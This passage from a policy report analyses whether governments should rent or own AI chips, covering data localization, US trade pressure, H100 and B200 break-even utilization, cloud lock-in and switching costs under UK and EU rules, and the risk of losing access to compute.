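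Some governments hope that localization will create enough local demand to support a data centre industry. The World Bank's *Compute* chapter says a well-planned local data centre can bring growth and jobs, but only with affordable energy and large local demand. It also warns of strained power grids and higher land prices. Ireland, the Netherlands and Singapore have temporarily paused new construction to protect their grids. A localization law can redirect the demand a poor country already has, but demand from a few ministries and banks may not fill an AI data centre.

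The demand doesn't necessarily go to domestic owners either. The EU has put conditions on sending personal data abroad for decades and tightened them in 2018, yet European cloud providers lost about half their market share between 2017 and 2022. The conditions may not have caused that loss, but they didn't prevent it. American companies built data centers in Europe and kept their customers.

Evidence on the cost of localization comes mostly from economic models. The European Centre for International Political Economy, a think tank that favours free trade, estimated in 2014 that localization and related data rules would reduce economic output by 0.1 percent in India, 0.5 percent in Indonesia and 1.7 percent in Vietnam. These estimates show that costs can vary a lot between countries, but they are a poor guide to present costs because they predate modern AI and include laws that were only proposed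 at the time.

The European Commission Regulatory Scrutiny Board's *Impact assessment / Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) includes a negative second opinion on the Commission's analysis. The board later let the work proceed but wanted the summary of costs and benefits to include the costs of moving data and software between providers. Those costs could be large for a public body with years of software built on one American cloud.

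Localization can also limit which AI services people can use, because hyperscalers don't offer their largest models in every region. A bank that must process data at home may have to use a smaller model than a competitor abroad. Data stored at home is also still subject to American warrants if an American company operates the data centre.

### American pressure to loosen the rules

The US government has opposed localization for years, mostly through trade agreements. The United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement, in force since 2020, bars each country from requiring a company to "use or locate computing facilities" in its territory as a condition of doing business there. Mexico therefore generally can't make an American retailer keep its customer data on Mexican servers.

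The ban has a large gap for governments, because the digital trade chapter doesn't cover government procurement or information that a government holds or a company processes for it. As far as that chapter is concerned, a Mexican health ministry could still require patient records to be kept in a domestic data centre, or even a Mexican-owned one. For financial companies, the agreement bans local-server rules only while regulators have immediate and continuing access to records held abroad. This condition directly addresses concerns like the Reserve Bank of India's.

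US policy on data localization has been inconsistent. In October 2023, during World Trade Organization talks, the Biden administration withdrew its support for a ban on localization, saying it wanted room to regulate large technology companies at home. The Trump administration resumed opposition to localization. In a February 2025 memorandum, it listed foreign limits on cross-border data flows among the practices it considered unfair to American companies, and raised the possibility of tariffs in response.

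Washington pressed the point in tariff talks. In a joint statement in July 2025, Indonesia agreed to recognise the United States as a country with adequate data protection, which would make it easier to send Indonesians' personal data there. That commitment concerns the conditions for transfers and doesn't by itself remove the separate duty on Indonesian public bodies to process their data at home. In October 2025, Malaysia agreed to allow data transfers with appropriate protections, and not to make American cloud companies pay 6 percent of their Malaysian revenue into a domestic fund.

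The European Parliamentary Research Service says that the United States has also pushed harder for the EU to weaken its digital rules, and that most of the critics who call the cloud proposal discriminatory are from outside the EU. Smaller countries are less able to resist such pressure, especially if they also need American licences for their chips. Indonesia, Malaysia and Brazil could face demands to relax their data rules while asking Washington for easier access to hardware. They would find it easier to defend a narrow rule for health or defence records than a general rule for every company.

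## When is owning cheaper than renting?

Owning AI chips is cheaper than renting them if the owner can keep them busy. Under the assumptions below, an owned Nvidia H100 has to do useful work about 80 percent of the time to beat the prices of specialist cloud companies in November 2026. Less than 20 percent is enough to beat the much higher average price in Africa.

### The cost of a useful hour

A cloud customer can usually stop paying when the work stops. An owner has already bought the chip, so every idle hour makes the useful hours more expensive:

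Cost per useful chip-hour = (annual capital charge + annual running cost) / (8,760 × utilization)

A year has 8,760 hours, and utilization is the share of them in which the chip does useful work. The running cost covers electricity, cooling, staff and repairs. The capital charge works like a fixed mortgage payment, paying off the purchase with interest in equal annual amounts:

Annual capital charge = price × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

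The price is the full cost of getting one chip working, including its share of the server, the network and the building. The cost of capital, r, is the annual return that lenders or investors expect, and n is the number of years the chip stays in service.

Suppose a company pays $50,000 per installed chip, has a 15 percent cost of capital, uses the chip for four years and spends $3,500 a year running it. The purchase then costs about $17,500 a year, including $5,000 for the cost of capital. Running costs bring the total to $21,000 a year, or $2.40 an hour if the chip runs constantly. Each hour of use costs $4 at 60 percent utilization and $8 at 30 percent.

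The break-even utilization is the full-use cost divided by the rental price. If the rent is $4.80, the owner breaks even when the chip is busy half the time.

### What an H100 costs to rent

Specialist cloud companies, often called neoclouds, mainly rent out AI chips and usually charge less than hyperscalers. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October an index of their completed H100 rentals stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median of 36 advertised rates was $3.53. The index may be lower partly because it gives more weight to large rentals. One specialist, Massed Compute, listed the H100 at $2.73 that month, according to Mills's *Which GPU for Clef, JEV, and Kolibri* (2026). By 28 November, the H100's implied rental price was $2.95, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%*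 (2026).

The regional figures come from Signwl, a company that tracks cloud GPU prices. Its chief executive, Sarah Rees, told allAfrica that renting an H100 cost $13.55 an hour in Africa in May 2026, compared with a global average of $7.32.

| H100 rental price | Dollars per hour | Break-even utilization |
|---|---|---|
| Completed specialist rentals, October 2026 | 2.74 | 88% |
| Implied market price, late November 2026 | 2.95 | 81% |
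| Median advertised rate, October 2026 | 3.53 | 68% |
| Signwl global average, May 2026 | 7.32 | 33% |
| Signwl average for Africa, May 2026 | 13.55 | 18% |

Signwl's global average is more than twice the specialist prices. The figures come from different months, but that can't explain much of the gap, so the average is probably weighted toward the list prices of large clouds, which many big customers don't pay. A buyer who compares owning with those list prices could therefore conclude that owning saves money when renting from a specialist would cost even less.

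Rental prices also change quickly. The H100's rental price rose from $2.69 to $3.28 in the month to early September, according to figures from Ornn, a platform for trading computing power, cited in the Korean news report *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026). That increase would have lowered the break-even utilization from 89 to 73 percent. A government that takes a year to approve a purchase could find the comparison has changed by the time it signs.

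A cloud may also have no chips available at its quoted price. In September, *ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026), a comparison of GPU clouds, reported that "GPU supply has gone to zero". Two months later the shortage seemed to be easing, and The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus. The price indexes suggest that any fall in rental prices was small. According to 中财网's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026), a Chinese financial news report from 4 December, on-demand prices dipped once after a regulatory change, but spot prices were stable overall.

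### Why is Africa so expensive?

Rees blames limited supply and high energy costs, but energy can explain only a small part of the gap. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* puts the peak draw of an eight-chip H100 server at 10.2 kilowatts, or about 1.3 kilowatts per chip. Cooling and other overheads in a hot climate can raise that to 2.3 kilowatts per chip. For electricity alone to add $6.23 an hour, African data centres would have to pay about $2.70 more per kilowatt-hour than data centres elsewhere, which is many times any normal power price.

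Scarcity is the more likely cause. South Africa was the only African country with an AI cloud region in the Oxford census at the end of 2024, so customers who needed a chip on the continent had few sellers.

Elsewhere, large clouds charge fairly similar prices from country to country. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), compared Amazon's and Google's on-demand prices for chips of the H100's generation in January 2026. Prices in most of the countries studied were within 10 percent of each other, but South Korea's were 23 percent higher. None of the countries was in Africa, Latin America or Southeast Asia, so the comparison doesn't contradict Signwl's.

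African owners have higher costs too. *Bridging the new digital divide*, an article by the mobile industry trade body GSMA, points to high import taxes on hardware in countries such as Ethiopia. Suppose an owner pays $58,000 per chip after import tax, has a 20 percent cost of capital, and spends $7,500 a year on running costs because electricity is expensive. The cost of owning a chip in constant use rises to $3.41 an hour, but owning still breaks even with renting at $13.55 an hour if the chip is in use only 25 percent of the time.

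This makes a strong case for owning chips in Africa if the work has to stay there. If it doesn't, a Kenyan start-up can rent an H100 abroad for about $3, and that owner couldn't match the price at any level of utilization. The high local price therefore matters most for data that can't leave the country and for services that need very quick responses.

Currency can also matter, because an owner needs most of the dollars at once, to buy the hardware, while a customer of a foreign cloud needs them every month. GSMA notes that foreign-exchange restrictions limit access to cloud services in some African countries, and that devaluation raised the cost of computing in Nigeria. A company that earns naira and rents in dollars risks higher costs if the naira is devalued again. Buying the chips reduces that risk, unless the company borrows dollars for the purchase.

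### Better numbers for the inputs

The example's $50,000 is a reasonable round figure. GSMA reports prices of up to $40,000 for Nvidia's most powerful chips. Computing equipment is about 80 percent of the cost of building an AI data centre, according to Bank of America research cited by Phillips-Robins and colleagues. If $40,000 covers the chip and its share of the server and network, the building and power systems bring the total to $50,000. A buyer that already has a suitable data hall would pay less.

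The building will also outlast the chips. If the owner pays off $40,000 of equipment over four years and $10,000 of building over 12, the full-use cost falls from $2.40 to $2.21.

An H100, with its share of the server and cooling, uses between 13,400 and 20,100 kilowatt-hours of electricity a year at peak draw. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs $1,340 to $2,010, which leaves at least $1,490 of the $3,500 for everything else. At 20 cents in an inefficient building, electricity alone would cost about $4,000. But doubling the power price in that building adds only 23 cents an hour to the full-use cost.

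The cost of capital matters more. Phillips-Robins and colleagues use 6 percent after inflation for large technology companies. Smaller companies can pay far more, and the rate depends heavily on who their customers are. *The Perilous State of the AI Trade* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) reports that the specialist cloud company CoreWeave pays 7 percent on most of its debt because most of its signed customers have top credit ratings. But investors want 15 to 16 percent on the ordinary bonds that fund its next data centres.

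A domestic company without long-term customers is more like the second case. A government can often borrow for less because taxpayers have promised to repay the debt even if the project fails. If the ministry uses its own bond rate in the formula, it leaves out the risk that nobody will use the chips.

Service life is the least certain input. Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume that chips last four years and say the usual range is three to six. The table shows what the $50,000 chip costs at full use and, in brackets, the utilization at which owning it costs the same as renting at $2.95.

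| Cost of capital | 3 years of use | 4 years | 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | $2.53 (86%) | $2.05 (69%) | $1.56 (53%) |
| 10% | $2.69 (91%) | $2.20 (75%) | $1.71 (58%) |
| 15% | $2.90 (98%) | $2.40 (81%) | $1.91 (65%) |

A company that borrows at 15 percent pays 17 percent more for a chip with a four-year life than one that borrows at 6 percent. Hyperscalers borrow at lower rates than most local owners, so they have a cost advantage even before they negotiate bulk discounts or spread their engineers over more machines.

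The H100 offers some evidence that chips stay useful for longer. Nvidia released it in September 2022, and its rental price was rising four years later. The investor Michael Burry has argued that large technology companies exaggerate how long their chips will stay useful, which inflates their reported profits. The 2026 prices are evidence against his claim so far, but 정 attributes them to a shortage of newer chips, and they could drop when that shortage ends.

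Falling rents would hurt an owner even if the chips kept working. Suppose the H100's rent starts at $2.95 and falls by 20 percent a year. With a 15 percent cost of capital, that is equivalent to a steady rent of $2.26 over four years. Owning the chip costs $2.40 even at full use, so renting would be cheaper however much the chip was used.

### New chips and long contracts

Most governments buying a cluster now would want newer chips than the H100. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in October 2026 that a gigawatt of AI infrastructure costs about $50 billion, or $50 million per megawatt, according to *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). At the end of 2025, OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, had about 100,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips running on some 200 megawatts, or 2 kilowatts per chip. At Huang's figure, each installed chip would cost very roughly $100,000.

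If the running cost also doubles, to $7,000, the full cost comes to $4.80 an hour at full use. The B200, a chip of the same generation as the GB200, had an implied rental price of $9.52 an hour in late November, so an owner would break even at 50 percent utilization. Owning looks much better here than for the H100.

That advantage may not last. The break-even utilization would have been 71 percent at September's price of $6.75, and it is 66 percent if rents start at $9.52 and fall by 20 percent a year. 中财网 reports that cloud companies can recover the cost of their chips in about nine months at current rents. Profits that high should attract more suppliers, and they may be gone before a buyer who has to wait two years for a data centre can benefit.

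An owner also commits for several years, so the fairest comparison is with a rental contract of similar length. Cape Fear Advisors found that CoreWeave earned about $40 million per megawatt a year on contracts of three to six months, while five-year contracts across the industry earned $9.7 million to $18.7 million. If each chip uses 2 kilowatts, renting one on a five-year contract costs about $2.20 to $4.30 an hour, less than the $4.80 it would cost to own.

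Buyers in that comparison include Microsoft and Nvidia, and a health ministry shouldn't expect the same terms. But even a smaller discount could remove most of the advantage of owning. Long-term discounts can also make it harder to leave a supplier, which the hourly rate doesn't reflect.

Renting avoids the cost of idle chips only if the customer can give them back. Customers with a long contract pay for idle hours, just as owners do. Some AI start-ups may have rented more servers than they need and are trying to rent them out to others, according to brokers cited in The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*.

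### Carnegie's ten-country model

The Carnegie researchers also modelled the finances of a 100-megawatt AI data centre to see where a hyperscaler would earn the most from it. They applied the model to the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Finland, the Emirates, India, South Korea and Australia.

The model adds up the costs, taxes and revenue of the same imaginary data centre over 12 years, with new chips every four years, and includes the estimated value of the business afterwards. The first chips rent for $10 an hour, and their rental price falls as newer ones arrive. Phillips-Robins and colleagues averaged the results of two versions, one in which the company generates its own power from gas until it gets a grid connection and one in which it waits for the grid. They assumed the same rental income everywhere, so the differences between countries come from costs,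 taxes and construction times.

The chips cost about the same everywhere because Nvidia dominates the market and sells to the whole world. Cheap land and labour can reduce only the remaining fifth of the construction cost. If a country could build the shell, power and cooling systems for 30 percent less, the whole project would be only 6 percent cheaper.

Delay costs more than any of the other changes below. The figures are for a US data centre with a life cycle value of roughly $10 billion:

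| Change | Loss of value |
|---|---|
| One-year delay | $550 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| State tax incentives end | $338 million |
| 20 percent tariff on servers, with 60 percent passed on to the buyer | $172 million |

Delay is costly mainly because the money arrives later. At a 6 percent cost of capital, $10 billion a year from now is worth about $9.43 billion today, a loss close to the model's. Electricity matters less because it costs under 5 percent of the data centre's revenue in the main scenario, so doubling its price would take less than another 5 percent.

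Delay is even more expensive for a company with a high cost of capital. At 15 percent, waiting a year reduces the value of the same future income by 13 percent. The loss is larger if the chips have arrived but the building has no power. A company with 1,000 of the $50,000 chips in a warehouse would have a capital charge of $17.5 million for the year and no compute to sell, and its chips would be a year older.

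Delays particularly affect domestic owners in the five countries covered by the November 2026 rule because, unlike American buyers, they have to wait for a US licence. EconoTimes reported in late November that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to hold server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries. A local company that had already rented a hall and hired staff would pay for both while it waited.

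India came fifth of the ten, behind the Emirates, the United States, Finland and Canada. Construction and labour cost much less there than in the United States, but projects take longer. The researchers estimate that an Indian data centre that waits for a grid connection takes 39 months from announcement to first operation, compared with 30 months for an American one. The operator Colt took six years to open a 100-megawatt site in Mumbai after buying the land.

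If India cut a year from its construction time, it would rise to second place. Its 20-year tax holiday could be worth more than half a billion dollars to an eligible data centre, about as much as saving that year. The researchers consider faster approvals a cheaper way to attract investment. They say the holiday is for foreign operators with global customers, so it might not help an Indian company that serves Indian hospitals.

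The model's estimates of construction times outside the United States carry only moderate to low confidence, and it covers a hyperscaler that can pay for the project from its own cash. Most national clusters are far smaller, and many could go into an existing hall, which would avoid some of the delay. The model also doesn't compare owning with renting. It does show that, for a government considering ownership, the date its chips start work matters more than a few cents on its electricity price.

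### How busy are owned chips?

Of all the inputs, a new owner is most likely to misjudge utilization. Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume 70 percent, with chips nearly always busy while they are new and used for training, and less busy later when they run finished models. They also cite a BloombergNEF forecast of 69 percent for all data centres by 2035. At 70 percent, the H100 in the example costs $3.43 per useful hour, well above the $2.95 market price in late November but slightly below October's median advertised rate.

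The headline of an opinion piece by Sherman (2026), *Why 95% of enterprise GPUs sit idle*, implies a much lower utilization of 5 percent, at which a useful hour would cost $48. That figure is for companies' chips, and Carnegie's 70 percent is for a hypothetical hyperscaler site. A ministry planning a national cluster would get a better estimate of its own utilization from the job records of the universities and agencies it expects to serve.

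Those records can overstate utilization, because booked chips sometimes sit idle. A researcher might book eight chips overnight for a job that crashes after three hours. If users book 80 percent of a cluster's hours but their programs run for only three-quarters of that time, utilization is 60 percent. Cloud customers waste booked hours too, but they see them on the next bill, while users of a free national cluster may not notice.

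A chip running slowly still counts as busy in this formula. Poor software can make a training job take twice as long on an owned or a rented chip, so it raises the cost of both owning and renting.

Operators of new clusters also need time to find users. If utilization is 20 percent in the first year, 50 percent in the second and 80 percent in the last two, the average over four years is 57.5 percent and a useful hour costs about $4.20. A government could shorten this period by signing up hospitals, universities and companies before it orders the chips, or by starting with a small cluster and expanding it once a queue forms.

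Someone has to pay for the unused capacity in the meantime. Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 planned a data centre in Kenya that would have started at 100 megawatts and grown to a gigawatt, about a third of the country's power output. allAfrica reported that G42 wanted government guarantees for the full expansion. Sandy Okoth, a director at Kenya's investment agency, said this would have made taxpayers liable for a private investment. The project did not go ahead. Such a guarantee can lower an operator's cost of capital, but only by moving the risk of low demand to the public.

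### Steady work and irregular work

A government can usually own enough chips to meet its constant demand and rent more for the peaks.

Suppose a national translation service needs 100 H100s around the clock and another 200 for ten hours every day. If it owned all 300, their average utilization would be 61 percent. But the first 100 would always be busy, while the other 200 would work only 42 percent of the time. Using the $21,000 annual cost from the example, the three options compare as follows:

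| Option | Annual cost at $2.95 an hour | Annual cost at $13.55 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Rent everything | $4.7 million | $21.8 million |
| Own 100, rent the rest | $4.3 million | $12.0 million |
| Own all 300 | $6.3 million | $6.3 million |

At the specialist price, a mixture of owned and rented chips is cheapest, because the 200 daytime chips would cost $5.76 per useful hour to own, almost twice the rent. At the African price, even those chips are worth buying. The test is therefore whether the next chip would be busy enough to pay for itself, since average use can be high even when many chips are idle every night.

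A single large training run is a much clearer case for renting. If a university needs 1,000 H100s for two weeks a year, it can rent them for about $1 million at $2.95 an hour. Owning them would cost $21 million a year, and they would be idle for the other 50 weeks unless the university found other users.

Cloud companies can serve uneven demand because their customers have peaks at different times. A national cluster can get some of the same benefit by combining users. It could run chatbots for ministries during the day, then use the same chips at night to train models or process medical scans. That would raise utilization without more chips, provided the night jobs can wait and the system keeps each user's data separate.

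A shared cluster should run below full use, because as it approaches that point, a small rise in demand can create a long queue, and a researcher may lose days to save a few dollars an hour. An owner aiming for 80 or 90 percent utilization needs plenty of work without a deadline, or permission to send urgent jobs to a cloud. For some users, a subsidy will make renting cheaper however heavily they would use their own chips. India's national scheme charges 65 rupees a chip-hour, less than a dollar, which is below the full-use cost in every example here.

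## Who sets the price, and how hard is it to leave?

Cloud companies set the price of renting AI chips, and Nvidia has the most influence over the price of owning them. A cloud customer can usually move its data out for little or nothing, but rewriting software and breaking a contract early can be expensive. An owner avoids most of those costs until it needs new chips, and then has few suppliers to choose from.

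Pricing power is a seller's ability to raise prices or worsen terms without losing most of its customers. A cloud that is cheap today can still have a lot of pricing power if its customers would find it hard to leave when the contract ends.

### What ties a customer to one cloud

Lock-in, the cost and difficulty of moving to another supplier, often begins with services that only one cloud sells, such as its own database or login system. Engineers have to rewrite an application that uses these services before it can run elsewhere. A rented chip running open-source software is much easier to replace.

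Cloud providers usually let customers bring data in free but charge "egress fees" for taking it out. Many also give discounts to customers who commit to spending a set amount over several years. Customers who leave early may have to pay the rest of that amount, and the commitment gives them a reason to keep their new projects with the same company.

Staff who have spent years on Amazon's tools need time to learn Microsoft's. Software licences can also make it harder to switch. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found that Microsoft sometimes charged Amazon and Google more for its software than it charged its own cloud customers, which makes that software more expensive to run on a rival's cloud.

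Switching may not remove the currency risk of renting, because rival clouds often bill in dollars too.

### What it would cost a public agency to move

Suppose a public agency keeps 200 terabytes of satellite images with Amazon and runs its own model, with 70 billion parameters, on 20 rented H100s. Security Boulevard's *AWS data transfer costs* (2026) gives Amazon's approximate rates in June. The first 10 terabytes each month cost 9 cents a gigabyte, the next 40 cost 8.5 cents, the next 100 cost 7 cents and anything more costs 5 cents:

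10,000 × $0.09 + 40,000 × $0.085 + 100,000 × $0.07 + 50,000 × $0.05 = $13,800

At two bytes per parameter, the model takes up about 140 gigabytes, so moving it adds $7. CloudZero, which sells cloud cost management software, lists higher starting rates for some regions, including 12 cents per gigabyte in Asia Pacific and 15.4 cents in Cape Town. Even at the Cape Town rate with no volume discount, the bill would be about $31,000.

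The agency might not have to pay this. According to AWS's *Amazon EC2 On-Demand Pricing*, eligible customers can transfer their data free when they move all of it off Amazon's cloud or off one of its services.

The other costs depend on the agency, and the table is based on three assumptions about it. Five engineers on $40,000 a year need six months to adapt and test the software. The agency runs the model on both clouds for 60 days at $2.95 per chip-hour. It also leaves a contract worth $500,000 a year one year early.

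| Cost of moving | Amount |
|---|---|
| Transferring the images | $13,800, or nothing under the exit programme |
| Transferring the model | $7, or nothing under the exit programme |
| Engineers | $100,000 |
| Running both clouds for 60 days | $85,000 |
| Unspent commitment | Up to $500,000 |

If the agency waits until the contract ends, it avoids the last cost and pays about $185,000. This gives a rough measure of Amazon's pricing power over it:

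Highest price before leaving pays off = rival's price + (cost of moving / chip-hours in the next contract)

Over a three-year contract, 20 chips provide 525,600 chip-hours, so moving costs 35 cents per chip-hour. If a rival charges $2.95, Amazon could charge up to about $3.30 before the agency would save money by leaving. If the agency looks only one year ahead, Amazon could charge about $4.

Egress fees matter more to a customer that uses two clouds permanently. If the agency left its images with Amazon but sent all of them to a cheaper cloud every month for training, it would pay $13,800 each time, or about $166,000 a year. It could avoid this by keeping a second copy at the cheaper cloud, but would then pay for storage twice. Some clouds, including Cloudflare and Wasabi, don't charge for egress, according to *Cloud egress / data-transfer price comparison* (2026).

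A slow connection can also make it harder to leave, especially if the agency wants to move its data to its own cluster. Sending 200 terabytes takes about 19 days at one gigabit per second and 185 days at 100 megabits per second.

### What the British investigation found

The most detailed public evidence comes from the CMA, which concluded in July 2025 that competition in cloud services was not working well. The CMA's *Summary of final decision* (2025) gives these market shares for the UK and the European Economic Area in 2024:

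| Company | Basic computing, storage and networking | Tools for building and running applications |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 30–40% | 20–30% |
| Amazon | 30–40% | 10–20% |
| Google | 5–10% | 5–10% |

Fewer than 1 percent of customers switched provider each year. That doesn't prove lock-in, because satisfied customers stay too, and many told the CMA they valued the quality and innovation of the large clouds. Profits are better evidence, because Microsoft and Amazon had for years earned returns substantially above their cost of capital, and strong competition would normally reduce such returns. Using 5 percent as an illustration, not an estimate of the real overcharge, the CMA calculated that if prices were that much too high, British customers would be overpaying by about £500 million a year.

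These findings apply more to an agency's databases and websites than to the AI chips it rents. The CMA found that AI had not yet changed competition between clouds much, partly because most customers for rented AI chips were companies developing models. Low-priced specialist clouds also make chip rental more competitive. But an agency whose data is already with Microsoft may prefer to rent its chips there, and the CMA expects AI to influence the choice of cloud more in future.

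British regulators have taken different views of discounts for committed spending. Computer Weekly's *The CMA anti trust investigation into AWS and Microsoft explained* reports that Ofcom, the communications regulator, raised concerns that these discounts encourage customers to rely on one cloud. The CMA decided that the discounts did not harm competition in their current form, because rivals could match them profitably. That may be true when a customer is choosing a contract, but a rival's matching discount doesn't help a customer who wants to leave halfway through.

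### From recommendations to voluntary promises

The investigation recommended that the CMA consider giving Microsoft and Amazon "strategic market status" in cloud services, which would let it impose binding rules on them. In March 2026 its board accepted voluntary steps instead. The CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026) lists what the companies promised British customers:

- Free data transfers for at least 180 days when a customer switches, up from 90 days at Amazon and 60 at Microsoft. This also applies to customers who leave only one service.
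- Transfers at cost for customers who use several clouds at once.
- Direct links between their data centres and those of rivals.

Tech Policy Press' *UK Cloud Regulator Opts for Voluntary Commitments, Launches Microsoft Investigation* points out that the commitments are non-binding. But the companies agreed to put the data transfer terms into customers' contracts, so customers could enforce them. To impose its own rules, the CMA would first need to open a formal investigation and designate the companies.

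*UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by October both companies had dropped the switching fees and begun linking their data centres to rivals', starting with Google's. The CMA still wanted them to make it easier to manage logins across clouds and to move whole systems. It plans another review in spring 2027. The CMA has also proposed giving Microsoft strategic market status in business software, which would let the regulator tackle the licence prices. It expects to decide by February 2027.

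### The right to switch in the EU

The EU has gone further and written switching rights into law. Under the Data Act (text on EUR-Lex), clouds can charge no more than their own costs for switching until 12 January 2027, and nothing after that. They can require at most two months' notice, and the move should normally take no more than 30 days after that. If this is technically impossible, the cloud can take up to seven months. The customer can also extend the period once.

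These rights apply when customers move to their own machines as well as to another cloud, so a European hospital could rent chips first and buy a cluster later without paying to get its data back.

The law doesn't ban penalties for ending a contract early, but the cloud provider has to disclose them before the customer signs. It also doesn't require the provider to hand over technology protected by trade secrets or intellectual property. An agency that adapts an open-weight model can take the result with it when it leaves, but one that adapts a closed model may have to leave the result behind and start again.

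Proposed amendments would exempt some custom-made services from most of the switching rules if the customer signed before 12 September 2025. *The Digital Omnibus proposal*, a summary by the law firm Taylor Wessing, explains that basic computing services would not be exempt and that the ban on switching charges would remain. Renting AI chips directly would probably count as a basic computing service, so the exemption shouldn't affect it much.

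On 8 December 2026 the European Commission also designated Amazon and Microsoft as "gatekeepers" in cloud services under the Digital Markets Act, its competition law for the largest technology companies. They have six months to comply, according to the Commission's *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act*. Kirkwood (2026), in *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight*, reports that they could face fines of up to 10 percent of worldwide turnover. Kirkwood notes that few of the law's duties were written for cloud services, and the Commission is still investigating how well those duties suit them.

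### Can smaller countries do the same?

The CMA reports that Brazil's competition authority has opened an investigation into Microsoft's conduct in business software and cloud computing, and that Japan's is examining whether Microsoft makes it hard to combine its cloud with others.

Many smaller countries have laws against abuse of a dominant position, but a law gives a regulator little power over a company that could do without the country's business. British customers spent £10.5 billion on cloud services in 2024, while recorded US cloud exports to all lower-middle-income countries totaled only about $170 million in 2023. The trade figures probably miss a lot of spending, but the difference is large enough to suggest that Kenya's regulator, for example, would have far less leverage than Britain's. A government may also worry about American retaliation if it targets American companies.

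Contracts are a more practical tool for most countries. A ministry can ask for the terms Amazon already gives British customers: free transfers for 180 days and at-cost transfers between clouds. Amazon can refuse, but it can't easily argue that the terms are unworkable. The ministry should ask before it signs, while it can still choose another supplier.

### The owner's supplier

An owner pays no hourly rate that a cloud provider could raise, and it owes nothing more for the chips it already has if market prices double. But it has to buy replacements every few years, usually from Nvidia. Owners face lock-in too, because changing chip vendors means rewriting software.

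If Nvidia and its server partners raised equipment prices by 20 percent, the cost of an H100 in constant use would rise from $2.40 to $2.72 an hour under the previous example's assumptions. The increase would affect only new purchases. Clouds also buy from Nvidia and may pass the increase on to their customers, who might feel it sooner or later than an owner would, depending on when their contracts end.

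Hyperscalers have more bargaining power with Nvidia than a ministry does. They order very large numbers of chips and can commit to purchases years ahead, and Amazon and Google also design their own chips. A ministry that wants 1,000 chips once every four years offers Nvidia little future business.

Size can matter even more when chips are scarce, because the seller has to decide who waits. A supplier has good commercial reasons to serve its largest and most regular customers first. Outsiders can't easily measure how far Nvidia does this, because shipment dates also depend on when customers ordered and whether their data centres are ready.

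The memory shortage of 2026 added another bottleneck. AI chips need large amounts of very fast memory, and only three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all of it. A country could buy from a rival to Nvidia and still have to wait for the same memory. Such a shortage doesn't affect chips already running in a domestic cluster, but it can delay the cluster's expansion.

An owner can reduce the risk by buying some chips each year. A ministry that replaces 250 chips a year faces four smaller price risks rather than one large one, and can try a different vendor for one batch. It may lose a bulk discount, and its engineers would have to manage several generations of hardware.

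### Ways to get a better deal

Agencies can get better terms by buying together. Ten agencies that each need 20 chips could negotiate for 200 and share the cost of the tender and the lawyers. An order of that size might interest a specialist cloud, although it would still be tiny for Nvidia.

A joint tender can also reduce competition if it asks for chips, databases, storage and office software in one package, because only a hyperscaler may be able to bid. Smaller British cloud providers complained that public purchasing was a barrier for them, and some argued that agencies did not put contracts out to tender fairly, according to Tech Policy Press. A government can keep more bidders by buying the chips separately from everything else.

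Specialist clouds are the most useful rivals when an agency only needs to rent chips, because it can move a training job to them without moving its whole computer system. But some have expensive debts and may not last, so the agency should be able to leave them quickly too.

Chinese clouds are a realistic alternative in fewer places, and because of US export controls, what they can offer increasingly depends on how good Chinese chips are. If a government threatens to switch to a Chinese cloud to get better terms from Amazon, Amazon may not believe it unless the government is willing to sign with the Chinese provider.

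Portable software makes it easier to leave any supplier. Engineers can package a program with everything it needs in a "container" and manage containers with Kubernetes, an open-source system that runs on all the main clouds and on owned machines. In return, the agency gives up some convenient services that only one cloud offers, and needs staff who can do more of the work themselves.

The CMA expects AI coding agents to reduce the engineering work of switching, at least to some degree. If they halved that work in the agency's case, moving would cost $135,000 rather than $185,000, and the amount Amazon could overcharge would fall from 35 to 26 cents an hour.

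A domestic cluster can strengthen a government's bargaining position with a cloud company if it already works and has room for more jobs. A plan to build one is a weak threat, because the company knows that construction may take years. But spare capacity is expensive. In the H100 example, each idle chip costs about $21,000 a year, or somewhat less if the owner can switch it off.

Suppose a government rents 1,000 chips and hopes that owning a cluster will help it negotiate a price cut of 50 cents per chip per hour. The cut would save $4.4 million a year, enough to pay for about 200 idle chips. But 200 chips can't replace 1,000, so the supplier might offer a discount on only part of the contract. The cluster makes more sense if it mostly does useful work that can wait, such as processing old records. The government could then pause that work and move urgent jobs to the cluster if the supplier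 asked for too much.

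## Can access be cut off, and does ownership prevent it?

A cloud company can cut off a customer within hours, and several have done so for political reasons. A country that owns its chips can keep using them even if a foreign cloud company cuts it off. But it can still lose access to new chips, spare parts and software updates. If the cluster occupies a single building, one missile or fire can also destroy it.

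| What happens | What a renter can lose | What an owner can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions on the customer or its country | The whole service, including access to stored data | New chips, parts, updates and support |
| Stricter export rules | Little at first, unless the rules cover rentals | Permission to expand the cluster or resell chips |
| The supplier enforces its terms | The account | Software and support that need a subscription |
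| The supplier leaves the market | The service, usually after some notice | Warranty, repairs and updates |
| Technical failure | The service until the provider repairs it | The service until the owner's staff repair it |
| Physical attack | The service, and any data without a copy elsewhere | The same, and the chips themselves |

### Two disputes over Microsoft accounts

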